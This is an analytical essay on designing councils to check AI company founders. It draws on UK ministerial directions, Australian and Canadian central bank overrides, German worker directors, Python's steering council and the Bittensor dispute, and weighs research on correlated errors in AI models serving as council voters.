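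The written objection can matter long after the decision. In 1991 the foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, ordered officials to fund the Pergau dam in Malaysia over their objection that it was a bad use of aid money. The dispute later became public, and in 1994 the High Court ruled the aid unlawful.

Civil Service World, a magazine for British officials, describes directions as historically the most powerful tool of a permanent secretary, the top official in a department. Yet ministers have issued them fairly often. The Northern Ireland Audit Office counted 82 directions by the UK government between 1998 and October 2022. Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds* reports that the yearly number rose from five in 2019 to 19 in 2020, mostly to support businesses during the pandemic. Some of these overrides were easy to defend. In May 2020, an official warned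 of "very high" risks in a scheme of emergency loans to small businesses, and the business secretary, Alok Sharma, replied that the benefits outweighed them. Civil Service World's *Business secretary overrules value-for-money concerns with ministerial directions for coronavirus schemes* sets out both positions, so readers could judge who was right.

Some evidence suggests that the threat of a direction changes decisions. Durrant, of the Institute for Government think tank, writes in *The increase in ministerial directions should not become a habit* that ministers who hear such warnings normally choose another option. The National Audit Office agrees in *Accountability to Parliament for taxpayers’ money* (2016) that the threat can prevent poor decisions. But it found no way to tell how often this happens, and concluded that officials were not using the power effectively. Several projects with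 obvious problems went ahead without a direction, including the National Programme for IT in the National Health Service, which ran from 2002 to 2011.

The auditors blamed the officials' incentives. Ministers had gained more say over senior appointments, and officials believed that standing up to them would damage their careers. In 2016, for example, the transport department's accounting officer asked for a direction before guaranteeing more money for a proposed garden bridge over the Thames. The head of the civil service had already emailed him to say that the prime minister and the chancellor were frustrated that one was needed, according to Civil Service World's *Garden Bridge ministerial direction caused "frustration" at centre of government*. The accounting officer got his direction, and the bridge was never built.

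The cost model counts only the harm an override does to the founder and leaves out the harm council members risk by objecting. If members depend on the founder for their pay or promotion, an adverse finding may hurt them more than overriding it hurts the founder. Turner's plan tries to protect members by barring managers from holding their findings against them in pay and promotion decisions, but it would be hard to prove that a manager had done so.

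A direction also protects the official who asks for it. Peter Riddell, then head of the Institute for Government, told Civil Service World that a permanent secretary wants the order as protection when questioned by Parliament, and that "a long period of vigorous argument" comes before it. The protection gives officials a reason to object that an employee on a company's review body may lack. A company could give council members a similar reason by making them answerable for the contracts they approve and releasing them from blame when the founder overrides them.

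Publishing overrides is no use unless the people who read them can act. Ferry, Murphie and Midgley, three accounting academics who gave evidence to a parliamentary committee in 2023, point out that ministerial directions ultimately rely on a Parliament with a majority willing to scrutinise the government. A founder who controls the company's votes is in a similar position to a minister with a loyal majority. The other shareholders may read about every override and be unable to do anything except sell their shares.

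Overrides also need to be published quickly, because a record that appeared months late would be little use to people hoping to stop the release of an AI model. Departments should publish direction letters promptly by default, according to *DAO 07/21 Parliamentary communications*, a letter from the Treasury.

### Overruling a central bank

Australia and Canada let their governments overrule the central bank on interest rates and other monetary policy, but only in public. Under Australia's Reserve Bank Act of 1959, the government and the bank must first try to agree. If they cannot, the government can set the policy by formal order and must accept responsibility for it. The Treasurer then has 15 sitting days to put the order before Parliament, along with statements from the government and the bank's board, so the public gets both sides of the argument at the same time.

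In Canada, the finance minister can give the central bank a written directive after consulting its governor and getting the cabinet's approval. The directive must be specific and apply for a stated period. The minister must publish it immediately and put it before Parliament within 15 days. The law does not require the bank to make a statement, but governors have made clear that they would probably resign over a directive they could not support.

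Canada adopted this rule after a bitter dispute. In 1961 the government disliked the policies of the bank's governor, James Coyne, but had no legal way to overrule him, so it introduced a bill to declare his post vacant. The Senate rejected the bill, and Coyne then resigned. His successor, Louis Rasminsky, took the job on the understanding that the government could overrule the bank openly and would take responsibility if it did. Parliament put this into law in 1967. An override procedure can therefore help a founder as well as a council, because the alternative may be a fight to remove the council's members.

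Neither government is known to have used its power. If one did, investors could sell the country's currency and bonds within minutes of the announcement, and the governor might resign. In the cost model, both the chance of a reaction and the damage would be high. By comparison, a British minister who overrules an official on a small grant may face only a few critical articles.

But the lack of overrides does not show that the banks always set the policy they wanted, because governments have other ways to influence them, such as appointing their leaders. Canada's central bank governor, John Crow, left at the end of his term in early 1994 after disagreeing with a new government about inflation targets, and the government did not need to issue a directive. A bank may also adjust its policy to avoid a confrontation.

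Australia recently debated whether to keep the government's unused power to overrule the central bank. In 2023, an independent review recommended abolishing the power to strengthen the bank's independence. The government at first agreed, but kept the power in its 2024 reforms after former treasurers from both main parties objected that elected politicians should have a last resort.

| Power to override | Who learns of it | Reasons given | Known uses |
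|---|---|---|---|
| UK ministerial direction | Public, unless confidential | Letters from the official and the minister | 82 from 1998 to October 2022 |
| Australian order to the central bank | Parliament and public | Statements from both sides | None |
| Canadian directive to the central bank | Parliament and public | The text of the directive | None |
| Turner's proposal | AI staff | None in the yearly report | Never adopted |

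### Why a low count is ambiguous

If a company reports no overrides for a year, the founder may have respected every finding, the council may have been too timid to make any findings, or the founder may have settled matters with its members before the formal review.

| What happened | Adverse findings | Overrides |
|---|---|---|
| The founder gave way each time the council objected | 6 | 0 |
| The council was afraid to object | 0 | 0 |
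| The founder agreed terms with members in advance | 0 | 0 |
| The founder proposed nothing objectionable | 0 | 0 |

Turner's plan to publish the number of adverse findings would distinguish the first row from the other three, but those three would still look identical. An agreement reached in advance may be good or bad, depending on whether the founder made the contract safer or persuaded members to keep quiet.

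The British figures have the same problem. The government published no directions between 2011 and 2014, just after the presumption of publication began. Publicity may have deterred ministers from overruling officials, or officials from objecting. Confidential directions make the count even less certain. When a member of Parliament asked whether the government had issued any since July 2024, the Treasury replied that it does not publish this information (Parallel Parliament, *Ministerial Powers*, 2026).

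Differences between governments are also hard to interpret. In the period when the UK government issued 82 directions, ministers issued 105 in Northern Ireland, five in Scotland and one in Wales. Northern Ireland had the most even though its rules are stricter, since a direction there also needs the approval of the finance minister or the whole cabinet. The Northern Ireland Audit Office could not explain the gap and recommended that officials look into it. About half of the 105 directions concerned the pandemic. The office notes that an official who requests a direction may be firmly upholding the rules or may want to pass the blame to a minister. Northern Ireland also issued no directions between January 2017 and January 2020, when it had no ministers.

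A council can also keep the count of overrides low by interpreting its standards generously. When ministers chose which English towns would receive money from a regeneration fund, they passed over some that had scored higher than the ones they picked. Officials decided this met the spending tests because the ministers had "provided a rationale", so they did not ask for a direction. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee later called the ministers' reasons vague. Ferry and colleagues cite the case when they ask whether officials use directions often enough. They also argue that officials should be able to demand one only when the grounds are clear and obvious. A council likewise needs standards specific enough for outsiders to see when it should have objected.

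One way to test for timidity is to start from known failures. The National Audit Office took projects that had gone badly wrong and checked whether anyone had asked for a direction. An outside reviewer could do the same for a company by listing its safety incidents and broken commitments and checking whether the council had objected to the decisions behind them. Some objections would be obvious only in hindsight, so the reviewer should consider what the council knew at the time. The reviewer could also judge a random sample of approved decisions without being told what the council had decided.

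To detect agreements made in advance, the company could keep each proposal as the founder first submitted it, along with any later changes. A reviewer could then see whether the council's influence made the proposal safer. These records would miss any conversation held before anyone wrote anything down.

The National Audit Office also wanted accounting officers to write formal assessments of major projects and make them available to Parliament even when no direction followed. The Treasury later asked departments to publish summaries. By 2022, the auditors found that departments often failed to publish these summaries, and that the published ones had too little detail for readers to understand the official's decision. A company that promised to publish its council's findings could fail in the same ways, so its charter should specify what each summary must contain and when it is due.

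## Who should sit on the council, and who should choose them?

Even a council with a veto and plenty of notice will fail if its members are unwilling to oppose the founder. Their willingness depends partly on character, which a charter cannot guarantee, and partly on who appoints them, pays them and can remove them.

### Five ways to fill a seat

| Who fills the seat | To whom the member answers | How a founder could gain influence |
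|---|---|---|
| The founder | The founder | Choose loyal people and replace those who object |
| The council itself | Fellow members | Choose the first members, who may then pick people like themselves |
| Staff or contributors, by election | The voters | Decide who is hired and promoted, or pay voters in shares |
| Governments or civil-society groups | The organisation that named them | Decide which organisations get a seat, or give them money |
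| A lottery | Nobody in particular | Shape the members' briefing and the options they choose from |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group shows the problem with letting a founder choose the council's members. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) describes the group's rules as of October 2024. The chief executive appointed the members after consulting the board, the membership rotated every year, and no rule protected members from removal. The board relied on the group for information about risks, so the chief executive was choosing the people who informed the board that oversaw him. A founder may listen more readily to people he picked himself, but that mainly helps when the council only gives advice.

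Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) also recommends that an oversight body control its own membership. This keeps the founder out of later appointments, but it also means that nobody outside the council can correct a poor choice of first members.

Letting staff elect council members gives those members a source of support other than the founder. Staff often know about a problem before outsiders do, and a secret ballot makes it hard to punish staff for their votes. But employees who own shares also profit from a risky release, and may elect people who agree with the founder about it.

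A council member nominated by an outside organisation does not depend on the founder for a career, but the organisation has its own interests. A defence ministry that buys the company's models would be unlikely to nominate someone who objects to military contracts. The charter should list the organisations that fill these seats so the founder cannot replace a critical organisation with a friendly one.

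*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes choosing a representative group of 100 Americans by lottery. They would serve for two years after a three-month briefing on AI. They would select three constitutions for AI models, and a company that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train its models on one of them. Frazier criticises Meta's Oversight Board as a body of elite lawyers, former policymakers and civil-society figures with no direct connection to the platform's users.

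If members are chosen by lottery, a founder cannot win them over in advance, because nobody knows who they will be. But experts from industry would help write their briefing, and AI companies would supply some of the constitutions on offer. A group chosen this way seems better suited to broad questions about values than to judging a technical risk report in ten days.

Combining the methods makes a council harder to capture. Suppose the founder names two of seven members, staff elect two, outside organisations name two, and those six choose the last. If loosening a safety rule takes five votes, no two groups can do it together, because they have at most four. Blocking takes three votes, so no group can block alone. If the founder won over both staff members, the founder's side would have four votes, enough to block a new restriction but not to loosen an old one.

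### What independence requires

Yoshino and Lemos are members of Meta's Oversight Board. In July 2026 they urged AI companies to create independent bodies that rule on specific decisions, and listed the minimum conditions:

- funding that the company cannot take back
- fixed, staggered terms, with removal only for cause
- members from around the world
- published decisions, with reasons
- a defined remit that can adapt as the company changes, and a duty to act
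- a clear distinction between binding decisions and advice, with a public response from the company to both

The list comes from experience on one board. Yoshino and Lemos describe that board as a work in progress, and they are hardly neutral about its merits. But several of the conditions also protect independent government agencies. At the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, governors serve staggered 14-year terms and the president can remove them only for cause. The bank funds itself from interest on government securities, so Congress cannot threaten its annual budget. Caputo suggests similar protections for safety teams inside AI companies.

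Staggered terms slow a takeover. Suppose a founder gains control of all future appointments to a seven-member council on which he has no allies. If members serve seven years and one term ends each year, he needs four years to appoint a majority and five years to reach five votes. If every term lasts one year, he can replace the whole council within a year. Yoshino and Lemos count one-year terms among the weaknesses of Anthropic's trust.

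A fixed term gives less protection if the member hopes for another one, because whoever grants the renewal has influence over them. A single long term avoids this but keeps a lazy or captured member on the council for longer. Removal for cause can deal with the worst cases. The charter must define the causes, such as serious misconduct or a hidden financial interest, and someone other than the founder must decide whether one applies.

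A company could secure the council's funding by paying several years' costs into a separate fund at the start. Caputo proposes setting aside money that does not depend on the company's growth. A fund made up of the company's own shares would not meet that condition, because members who blocked a profitable product would reduce their own council's funding. The founder would also regain some influence whenever the fund needed more money.

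Members need information that has not passed through the people they are checking. At OpenAI in 2024, one team tested models for dangerous abilities and reported to the Safety Advisory Group. If the group thought a risk was not real, it could recommend doing nothing. A council should therefore get results directly from the people who ran the tests, and be able to question them without an executive in the room. Part-time members also need their own analysts, because few could check a long technical report unaided. The founder should not control those analysts' pay or promotion.

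Recusal means that a member with a personal stake in a decision takes no part in it. Holding two posts can create such a stake, and OpenAI's nonprofit and company boards have members in common. A founder could abuse a recusal rule by accusing a critic of bias, so the other council members should decide who must step aside. If a decision needs a fixed number of votes, a recusal makes that number harder to reach, just as an absence does. A substitute chosen in advance by whoever filled the seat would prevent this.

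Protecting council members from dismissal and loss of funding frees them to resist the founder, but it also protects bad members, including those who do nothing. A duty to act and to publish reasons partly addresses this, since outsiders can at least see what the council decided and why.

### Worker-elected directors in Germany

Some of the best evidence on boards whose members come from different groups concerns German companies. A German stock corporation has an executive board, which runs the company, and a supervisory board, which appoints, monitors and can dismiss the executives. The supervisory board also takes part in major decisions such as large investments. Until 1994, workers at every stock corporation elected at least a third of the supervisory board. A reform exempted corporations founded after 10 August 1994, unless they grew to 500 employees. Older corporations had to keep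 their worker directors.

Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, used the cutoff as a natural experiment. They compared corporations founded shortly before it with those founded shortly after. The two groups might also differ because one was slightly older, so the economists made the same comparison among limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect:

effect of worker directors = (older − newer stock corporations) − (older − newer limited liability companies)

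The method works only if companies did not time their founding to avoid the rule. The economists found no unusual gap or cluster of new corporations around the cutoff. They also repeated the analysis with false reform dates four and eight years later to check that the method did not produce effects where there was no reform.

Worker directors had no detectable effect on wages, and *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026) reports that the data rule out a rise of more than about 4%. Pay inequality within companies and workers' share of revenue did not change either. Investment did not fall, although critics had predicted that owners would invest less for fear that workers would demand the proceeds. The 2019 version of the study estimated that companies with worker directors had 40 to 50% more long-term capital, while a later version by Jäger and colleagues concludes more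 cautiously that worker directors increased investment "if anything".

The rule raised women's share of supervisory board seats by 15 percentage points, or 43%, and had a similar but weaker effect on the executive boards that the supervisory boards appointed.

It is harder to tell how far the worker directors changed decisions, because the study measured companies' results, not boardroom votes. Supervisory boards reportedly take many decisions unanimously, which could mean that the worker directors persuaded the others or that they saw no point in voting against a majority. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2021) reviews surveys and interviews in which worker representatives report little influence over most corporate decisions, except those about immediate working conditions. One explanation is that the shareholders' directors can outvote them by voting together,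 even in companies with more than 2,000 employees, where workers have half the seats but shareholders hold the tie-breaking vote.

Jäger and colleagues offer two other explanations: many European companies already consult their workers informally, and unions and labour laws may already provide much of what worker directors would ask for. Worker directors might therefore matter more where these are absent. But Jäger and Schoefer cite similar results from France, where relations between workers and managers are more hostile.

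In Finland, a 1991 law gave workers a right to representation in companies with at least 150 employees, but let employers and workers negotiate its form. Most of the resulting arrangements involved more information sharing and less formal power than in Germany. Wages rose slightly and productivity rose more. Representatives without a veto can evidently be useful when both sides want to cooperate, but an oversight council also has to work when the founder does not want to cooperate.

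A founder could therefore give a few seats to staff or outsiders without losing much control. The number of seats matters most near the voting threshold. On a nine-member council with a two-thirds rule, three members cannot block anything, because the other six can pass a decision. A fourth seat would give them a veto. Workers almost never had a veto on the German boards, so those results do not show what a blocking minority would do. Worker directors are also meant to represent workers, who may care more about jobs than about a product's risks to strangers.

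### Python's elected council

Open-source projects give contributors more power than most companies give their staff. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, a programming language widely used in AI, had the final say over the language for almost three decades. He held the half-joking title of Benevolent Dictator for Life until July 2018, when he stepped down after a heated argument over a new feature. The core team, the volunteers who maintain the language, then voted on several proposals for replacing him.

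The winning proposal, by Nathaniel J. Smith and Donald Stufft, became Python's *PEP 13* (2018), which still governs the project. It gives the final say to a five-member steering council, which the core team elects by secret ballot after each major release. At most two members may work for the same employer. If three of the top five candidates share an employer, the lowest-ranked of the three loses the seat to the candidate in sixth place. If a member's job change breaks the limit, someone must resign. The stated reason is that even the appearance of one company dominating Python could erode trust.

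*PEP 8015*, a rival proposal, had the same limit. Its author later dropped the duty to resign after a change of employer because, according to the discussion *Flaw in PEP 8015 vote for Steering Committee*, one company buying another could force out a member who had done nothing wrong. *The External Council Governance Model* (Dower, 2018) proposed barring core developers from the council altogether. The core team preferred a council that could include core developers, who know the project best but have to keep working with their colleagues afterwards.

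The limit has a small gap because members with a conflict of interest must abstain and a decision needs a majority only of those who vote. If two members abstain, two colleagues from the same company can outvote the one who remains. An AI company's council could close the gap by requiring three votes for every decision. It could also extend the limit to people who depend on the same investor, or to AI members built by the same developer.

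Python gives its council members neither long terms nor protection from removal without cause. Any core developer can call for a vote of no confidence, and if another seconds it within a week, two-thirds of those voting can remove one member or the whole council. Members still do not depend on a founder to keep their seats, because the power to remove them belongs to the people who elected them. But the council has some influence over who those people are, since it can veto new core team members and, if four of its five members agree, expel existing ones. The council cannot change these rules itself, because any amendment needs two-thirds of the votes cast by the core team.

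Python's experience is weak evidence about how to restrain a founder who wants to stay in charge, because van Rossum gave up his power voluntarily. He won a seat on the first council, where he had one of the five votes.

### The dispute over control of Bittensor

The founder of Bittensor has kept control while promising to give it up. Bittensor is a network on which independent teams run AI projects, called subnets, and are paid regularly in the network's own digital currency, TAO. In December 2024, according to Bittensor's *Governance*, a senate of leading participants had to approve proposals from the three people who held the network's master keys. The developers have since removed the senate from the software. By mid-2026, Bittensor had no voting on the network, and three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation controlled every upgrade.

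On 9 April 2026 Covenant AI, which ran three of the best-known subnets, announced that it was leaving Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the three key-holders and making changes whenever he chose. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) quotes Dare's statement. He alleged that Steeves had suspended payments to Covenant's subnets, taken away its power to moderate its discussion channels, declared its infrastructure obsolete and sold tokens to put pressure on the company.

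Steeves replied the next day that he did "not have the ability to suspend emissions", the network's term for the payments. He said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's subnets because they were not running, and that this lowered the subnets' payments as any investor's sale would. The sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted that he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts, but said the posts were honest criticism. He said he was not sure what the accusation about infrastructure meant. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) points out that he did not answer the charge that he controlled the key-holders.

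Later events support Dare's general complaint better than his specific ones. In May, according to TAO Daily's *Bittensor Will Start Blocking Emissions on Bad-Actor Subnets Next Week*, Steeves announced that the network would block payments to some subnets case by case, including abandoned ones and those that exploited the payment system. Whoever controls the network can therefore stop payments, but this does not prove that Steeves stopped Covenant's in April. In a June essay, Steeves acknowledged that he and a few trusted engineers still set the network's core direction.

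He had resigned as the foundation's chief executive in February, a decision he discussed on This Week in Startups' *Can a Blockchain Actually Beat OpenAI?* (2026), but he evidently kept control.

Steeves defends his control by arguing that AI moves too fast for democratic decisions, and that handing over control too early would lock in mediocrity. He points out that Bitcoin's creator also ran that network alone for its first two and a half years. According to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Roadmap to a 1,000-Year Intelligence Federation*, he expects to give up control within about eighteen months, once further upgrades are working. But he will decide when the upgrades are working, and no outside body can hold him to the date.

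Bittensor's *Governance Plan* describes the replacement, in which two of the three key-holders would first approve a proposal and a council of up to 32 members would then review it. Sixteen seats would go to the accounts with the largest long-term holdings and sixteen to the owners of the most valuable subnets, with new members every 60 days. Because seats belong to accounts rather than people, a rich holder, including a founder, might be able to take several.

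The council would also have very little time. A proposal would take effect after a day, or up to two days if members objected, unless at least 51% voted to cancel it. On a full council, 17 members would have to notice the proposal, understand it and vote against it within two days, and members who did nothing would in effect be voting yes. In May, Steeves expected the new system that summer, but Bittensor's *Releases*, which lists the network's upgrades from July to October and several planned ones, does not include it.

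### Leaving with the code

Covenant's departure was an example of a check on founders that needs no council. Contributors to an open-source project are free to start a rival version, known as a fork, so a founder who depends on their work has a reason to treat them well, even if they have no vote. The AI Alliance, which supports open AI projects, relies partly on this freedom. It lets founders keep the technical leadership of their projects but requires them to publish their work under licences that generally allow anyone to reuse it.

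The strength of a threat to leave depends on what people can take with them. Covenant left with its team, models and research, but its three subnets stayed on the network, along with their income. Dare sold tokens worth about $10 million as he left, according to TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism*, and the price of TAO fell by 15% within two hours. That hurt Steeves, but also investors and contributors who had no part in the quarrel.

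Steeves first responded by proposing to tie a team's control of its subnet to how many tokens it locked up for the long term. Investors would then see well in advance if an owner was preparing to sell. Bittensor introduced a version of this in July. It made a sudden exit like Dare's harder but did not change the founder's own powers.

A project can make its contributors' threat to leave more credible by keeping shared assets out of the founder's control. Python's core team controls the project's website and code repositories, and the steering council works with a separate nonprofit, the Python Software Foundation, to manage the project's other assets. An AI project could let its council hold the project's name and signing keys. If most contributors broke with the founder, the council could then decide which version users received as the official update.

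Leaving is much harder at a company that keeps its models secret. Its researchers can resign, but they cannot legally take the model, and training another could cost more than they can raise. A fork also doesn't protect people outside the project from a dangerous model the founder has already published. And some contributors may leave because they find the founder's safeguards too strict. If they can copy the model, they can remove those safeguards.

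## Can AI systems serve as council members?

A council could give some of its seats to AI systems, in one of three roles. An adviser reads the documents and reports its findings to the human members, who are free to ignore them. A reviewer writes an opinion that the council must publish next to its own decision, so human members who disagree with it must do so publicly. A voter casts a vote that counts towards the consent threshold and can change the outcome.

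An AI adviser can become a voter in practice without any change to the council's charter. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that some boards have used AI to break a stalemate, which is usually the chair's job. If the human members split evenly and agree to follow the AI's answer, the AI has in effect cast the deciding vote.

### What the law allows

The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* requires every director to be a "natural person", meaning a human being. An AI system therefore cannot sit on a corporate board or on its committees, which consist of directors. Delaware was the legal home of 68% of the Fortune 500 in 2022, according to *AI in the Boardroom E5* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Fasken.

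AI advice is easier to fit into the law. Directors are legally protected when they rely in good faith on reports from the company's staff, or from anyone else they reasonably believe to be an expert and the company chose with reasonable care. The law refers to persons, so it is unclear whether a report straight from an AI system would count. Directors would probably be safer if a human expert checked the report and took responsibility for it.

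These rules govern directors, so a council created by contract outside the board could agree to count an AI system's vote. But the system could not sign the contract, sue the company for breaking it or be held liable for a careless decision. A person or organisation would have to hold the seat's legal rights. The charter would need to state whether that holder must vote as the AI recommends, since an AI whose recommendations the holder can reject is only an adviser.

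Delaware is considering a new type of company that an AI system could manage with no directors or employees. State officials announced the bill in June 2026, and it awaits the legislature's return in January 2027. The bill would not change the rule for directors of ordinary corporations. The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would allow these companies only in a supervised trial. The owner would have to open its records to an audit on request, including everything the AI system received or produced, and swear that it could shut the system down.

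The audit rule would suit an oversight council. The shutdown rule would need changing so that the founder could not remove a council member by switching it off. The bill's origins also involve a conflict of interest. According to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*, the official who would run the trial presented the plan with the founder of the firm building the technology.

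### AI systems on company boards

The best-documented AI voter is SKAI, a system on the board of Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund. The government is the fund's only shareholder, and the prime minister chairs the board. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (October 2025) presented SKAI as an independent board member with voting rights. The developers built it on a Kazakh language model, and it analyses the board's decisions since 2008.

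SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings held between its election on 26 September and the end of 2025, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*. The fund's chief executive said SKAI "voted on all the items" at its first meeting. The annual report lists each member's attendance but not their votes, so readers cannot tell whether SKAI ever opposed management.

SKAI's legal position is doubtful. Unicase Law Firm's *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (2025) points out that Kazakh company law also requires directors to be natural persons. The fund replied that a special law lets its shareholder elect the board. Unicase answers that this law determines who elects the members but doesn't change who is eligible. The firm advised investors to consider getting a written promise of compensation in case a court annulled a decision in which SKAI took part.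 Kazakhstan's financial regulator has since said that the appointment breaks the law, and the fund now describes SKAI's membership as a pilot.

Unicase also notes that SKAI depends on human operators, who upload its documents, set up its participation in meetings and sign its ballots when the board votes in writing. The board voted this way at 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025. Samruk-Kazyna first called SKAI independent, but the *Board of Directors* page of its sustainability report does not include SKAI among the board's four independent directors.

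| System | Organisation | Position | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKAI | Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan | Board member | One vote of eight, of disputed legality |
| Aiden Insight | International Holding Company, Abu Dhabi | Board observer | Comments and recommendations during meetings |
| Unnamed AI agent | Lloyds Banking Group, Britain | Tool for directors and executives | Help with agendas and analysis before meetings |

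With few exceptions, other companies have kept AI in an advisory role. A recruiter of directors told Birchall that he knew of boards that had given a bot a seat and a vote, but called this "very uncommon". The head of Board Intelligence, which makes AI software for boards, expects AI to interrupt meetings one day to point out mistakes, but calls giving it a formal vote "a dangerous leap".

### The case for AI members

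Human members are short of time. *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* (Jørgensen, 2026) says that directors meet only periodically and rely heavily on what executives choose to show them. Jørgensen works for Board Intelligence, so she has a commercial interest in the remedy, but the problem is real. An AI system could read a long risk report, the test results behind it and every earlier version within minutes. A review that takes part-time members ten days might take one, which would weaken the objection that councils are too slow for emergencies. The system could also examine every decision, while people would have to check a sample.

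An AI system also has no career to protect, unlike the British officials who hesitated to challenge ministers. It has no salary or friendships to lose, and it can repeat an objection without embarrassment. A director at one company that often buys others asks an AI system to argue against every deal, which spares colleagues an awkward argument.

Legal scholars have begun to take the idea seriously. In *Bots as Corporate Directors?*, Heminway (2026) praises an article in which Zhaoyi Li argues that an AI agent could serve effectively in a decision-making role like a director's.

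The model's developer does have interests, however. A rival company might gain if the council delayed a release, and a model from the founder's own company comes from the people under review. Supporters of AI members would use models from several developers, so that no single company's bias or mistake could decide a vote. This works only if the models have different biases and make different mistakes.

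### What seven votes are worth

Suppose seven members vote on whether a model is safe to release, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority is right whenever at least four members are:

| Members who are right | Possible combinations | Probability of each combination | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35 | 0.8⁴ × 0.2³ = 0.0033 | 11.5% |
| 5 | 21 | 0.8⁵ × 0.2² = 0.0131 | 27.5% |
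| 6 | 7 | 0.8⁶ × 0.2 = 0.0524 | 36.7% |
| 7 | 1 | 0.8⁷ = 0.2097 | 21.0% |

The last column adds up to 96.7%, so seven fairly good judges make one very good council.

Now suppose that 60% of the time all seven share one judgement, perhaps because they learned from the same material. On those occasions the council is no better than a single member. The rest of the time they err independently:

(0.6 × 80%) + (0.4 × 96.7%) = 86.7%

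The council's error rate has risen from about 3% to about 13%. Extra members would hardly help, because even a thousand could not bring it below 12%.

A stricter consent threshold does not solve the problem either. Suppose the model is unsafe and each member has a 20% chance of wrongly approving it.

| Votes needed to approve | Chance of approval if errors are independent | Chance of approval if members share a judgement 60% of the time |
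|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 3.3% | 13.3% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.5% | 12.2% |
| 7 of 7 | 0.001% | 12.0% |

Raising the threshold from four votes to five makes a wrong approval about seven times less likely if members judge independently, but it makes little difference if they often think alike, because most wrong approvals are then unanimous. The five-vote rule would also block about 18% of safe releases in this example, compared with 13% under a simple majority.

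### How often AI models make the same mistakes

The 60% in the example is an assumption, and it measures something different from the 60% reported in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). That paper compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on a public leaderboard. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random guessing among them would produce a match a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

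Some of this similarity has an obvious cause, such as a shared developer or basic design. But the more accurate two models were, the more often their mistakes matched, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A council would want the best models available, and their mistakes may be the most alike. The best models also make fewer mistakes, so this is no reason to prefer worse ones.

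AI models from different developers may not be independent. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Under a charter that required models from seven different developers, these two would have counted as separate members.

Council members usually vote yes or no. Li and Hai (2026) tested this kind of vote more directly in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. They had 28 models cast 174,384 votes to approve or reject items from four sets with known answers: factual claims, solutions to mathematical problems, computer programs, and answers to questions that invite popular misconceptions. For pairs of openly downloadable models from different families (series of related models, usually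 from one developer), the correlation between errors averaged about 0.6, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical.

Li and Hai treat each model's judgement as the sum of a part it shares with the others and a part of its own. Voting averages out the individual parts but leaves the shared part untouched, so the majority's error rate cannot fall below a floor however many members join. If every member is equally accurate and every pair equally correlated, the floor is:

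lowest error rate = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) ÷ √ρ)

Here p is each member's accuracy, ρ is the correlation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a score into a probability. If members are right 80% of the time and the correlation is 0.6, the floor is about 14%, so an unlimited number of such models would cut a single model's 20% error rate by less than a third.

Copies of one model helped even less. When Li and Hai asked the same model the same question several times, with some randomness in its answers, the typical correlation was 1.00, and taking the majority of three answers was almost no better than using one.

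They also looked for the best number of votes to require. Setting the threshold according to the costs of approving a bad item and rejecting a good one reduced the combined cost of errors by 13% compared with simple majority. Accounting for the correlations as well brought the reduction to 16%. A council can thus get most of the benefit just by weighing the costs of the two kinds of error. Li and Hai also warn that a unanimous yes can be weaker evidence than a yes with some dissent if models' errors are more alike on bad proposals than on good ones.

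### Does another developer's model help?

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba et al., November 2026) used a small panel of AI models to check 300 factual claims. Two models proposed quotations for or against a claim, software confirmed that the quotations were genuine, and an auditor model judged what each one proved without knowing which side it was meant to support. The software then worked out the verdict, or gave none if the auditor had accepted no quotations.

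The researchers first used one of Alibaba's Qwen models in every role, then replaced the auditor with a Gemma model of similar size from Google. They examined the tribunal's verdicts on claims that the Qwen model had judged wrongly on its own. With the Qwen auditor, 24 of 52 verdicts were wrong, compared with 32 of 59 with the Gemma auditor. The difference could be due to chance, but the new auditor did not bring the expected improvement.

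When the Qwen and Gemma models each judged the claims alone, they both got the same 124 claims wrong, and on 115 of those they gave the same wrong verdict. Their errors were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. The larger Qwen model often answered that there was not enough information, while the smaller one gave a definite verdict more often. Using the smaller model to audit the larger one's proposals produced the biggest gain, ten percentage points over the larger model alone. This only raised the larger model to the level the smaller one reached alone, a modest success for diversity.

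A council should therefore choose models by comparing their past mistakes. Li and Hai's results also support this, because they found no clear link between models belonging to the same family and making the same errors on bad items once they controlled for ability and subject.

### From facts to policy

Most of these tests had an answer key, but a council has none when it decides whether a military contract is acceptable or how much risk a release may carry. Two models may answer such a question differently because they give different weight to freedom and safety, and counting their votes does not show which is right.

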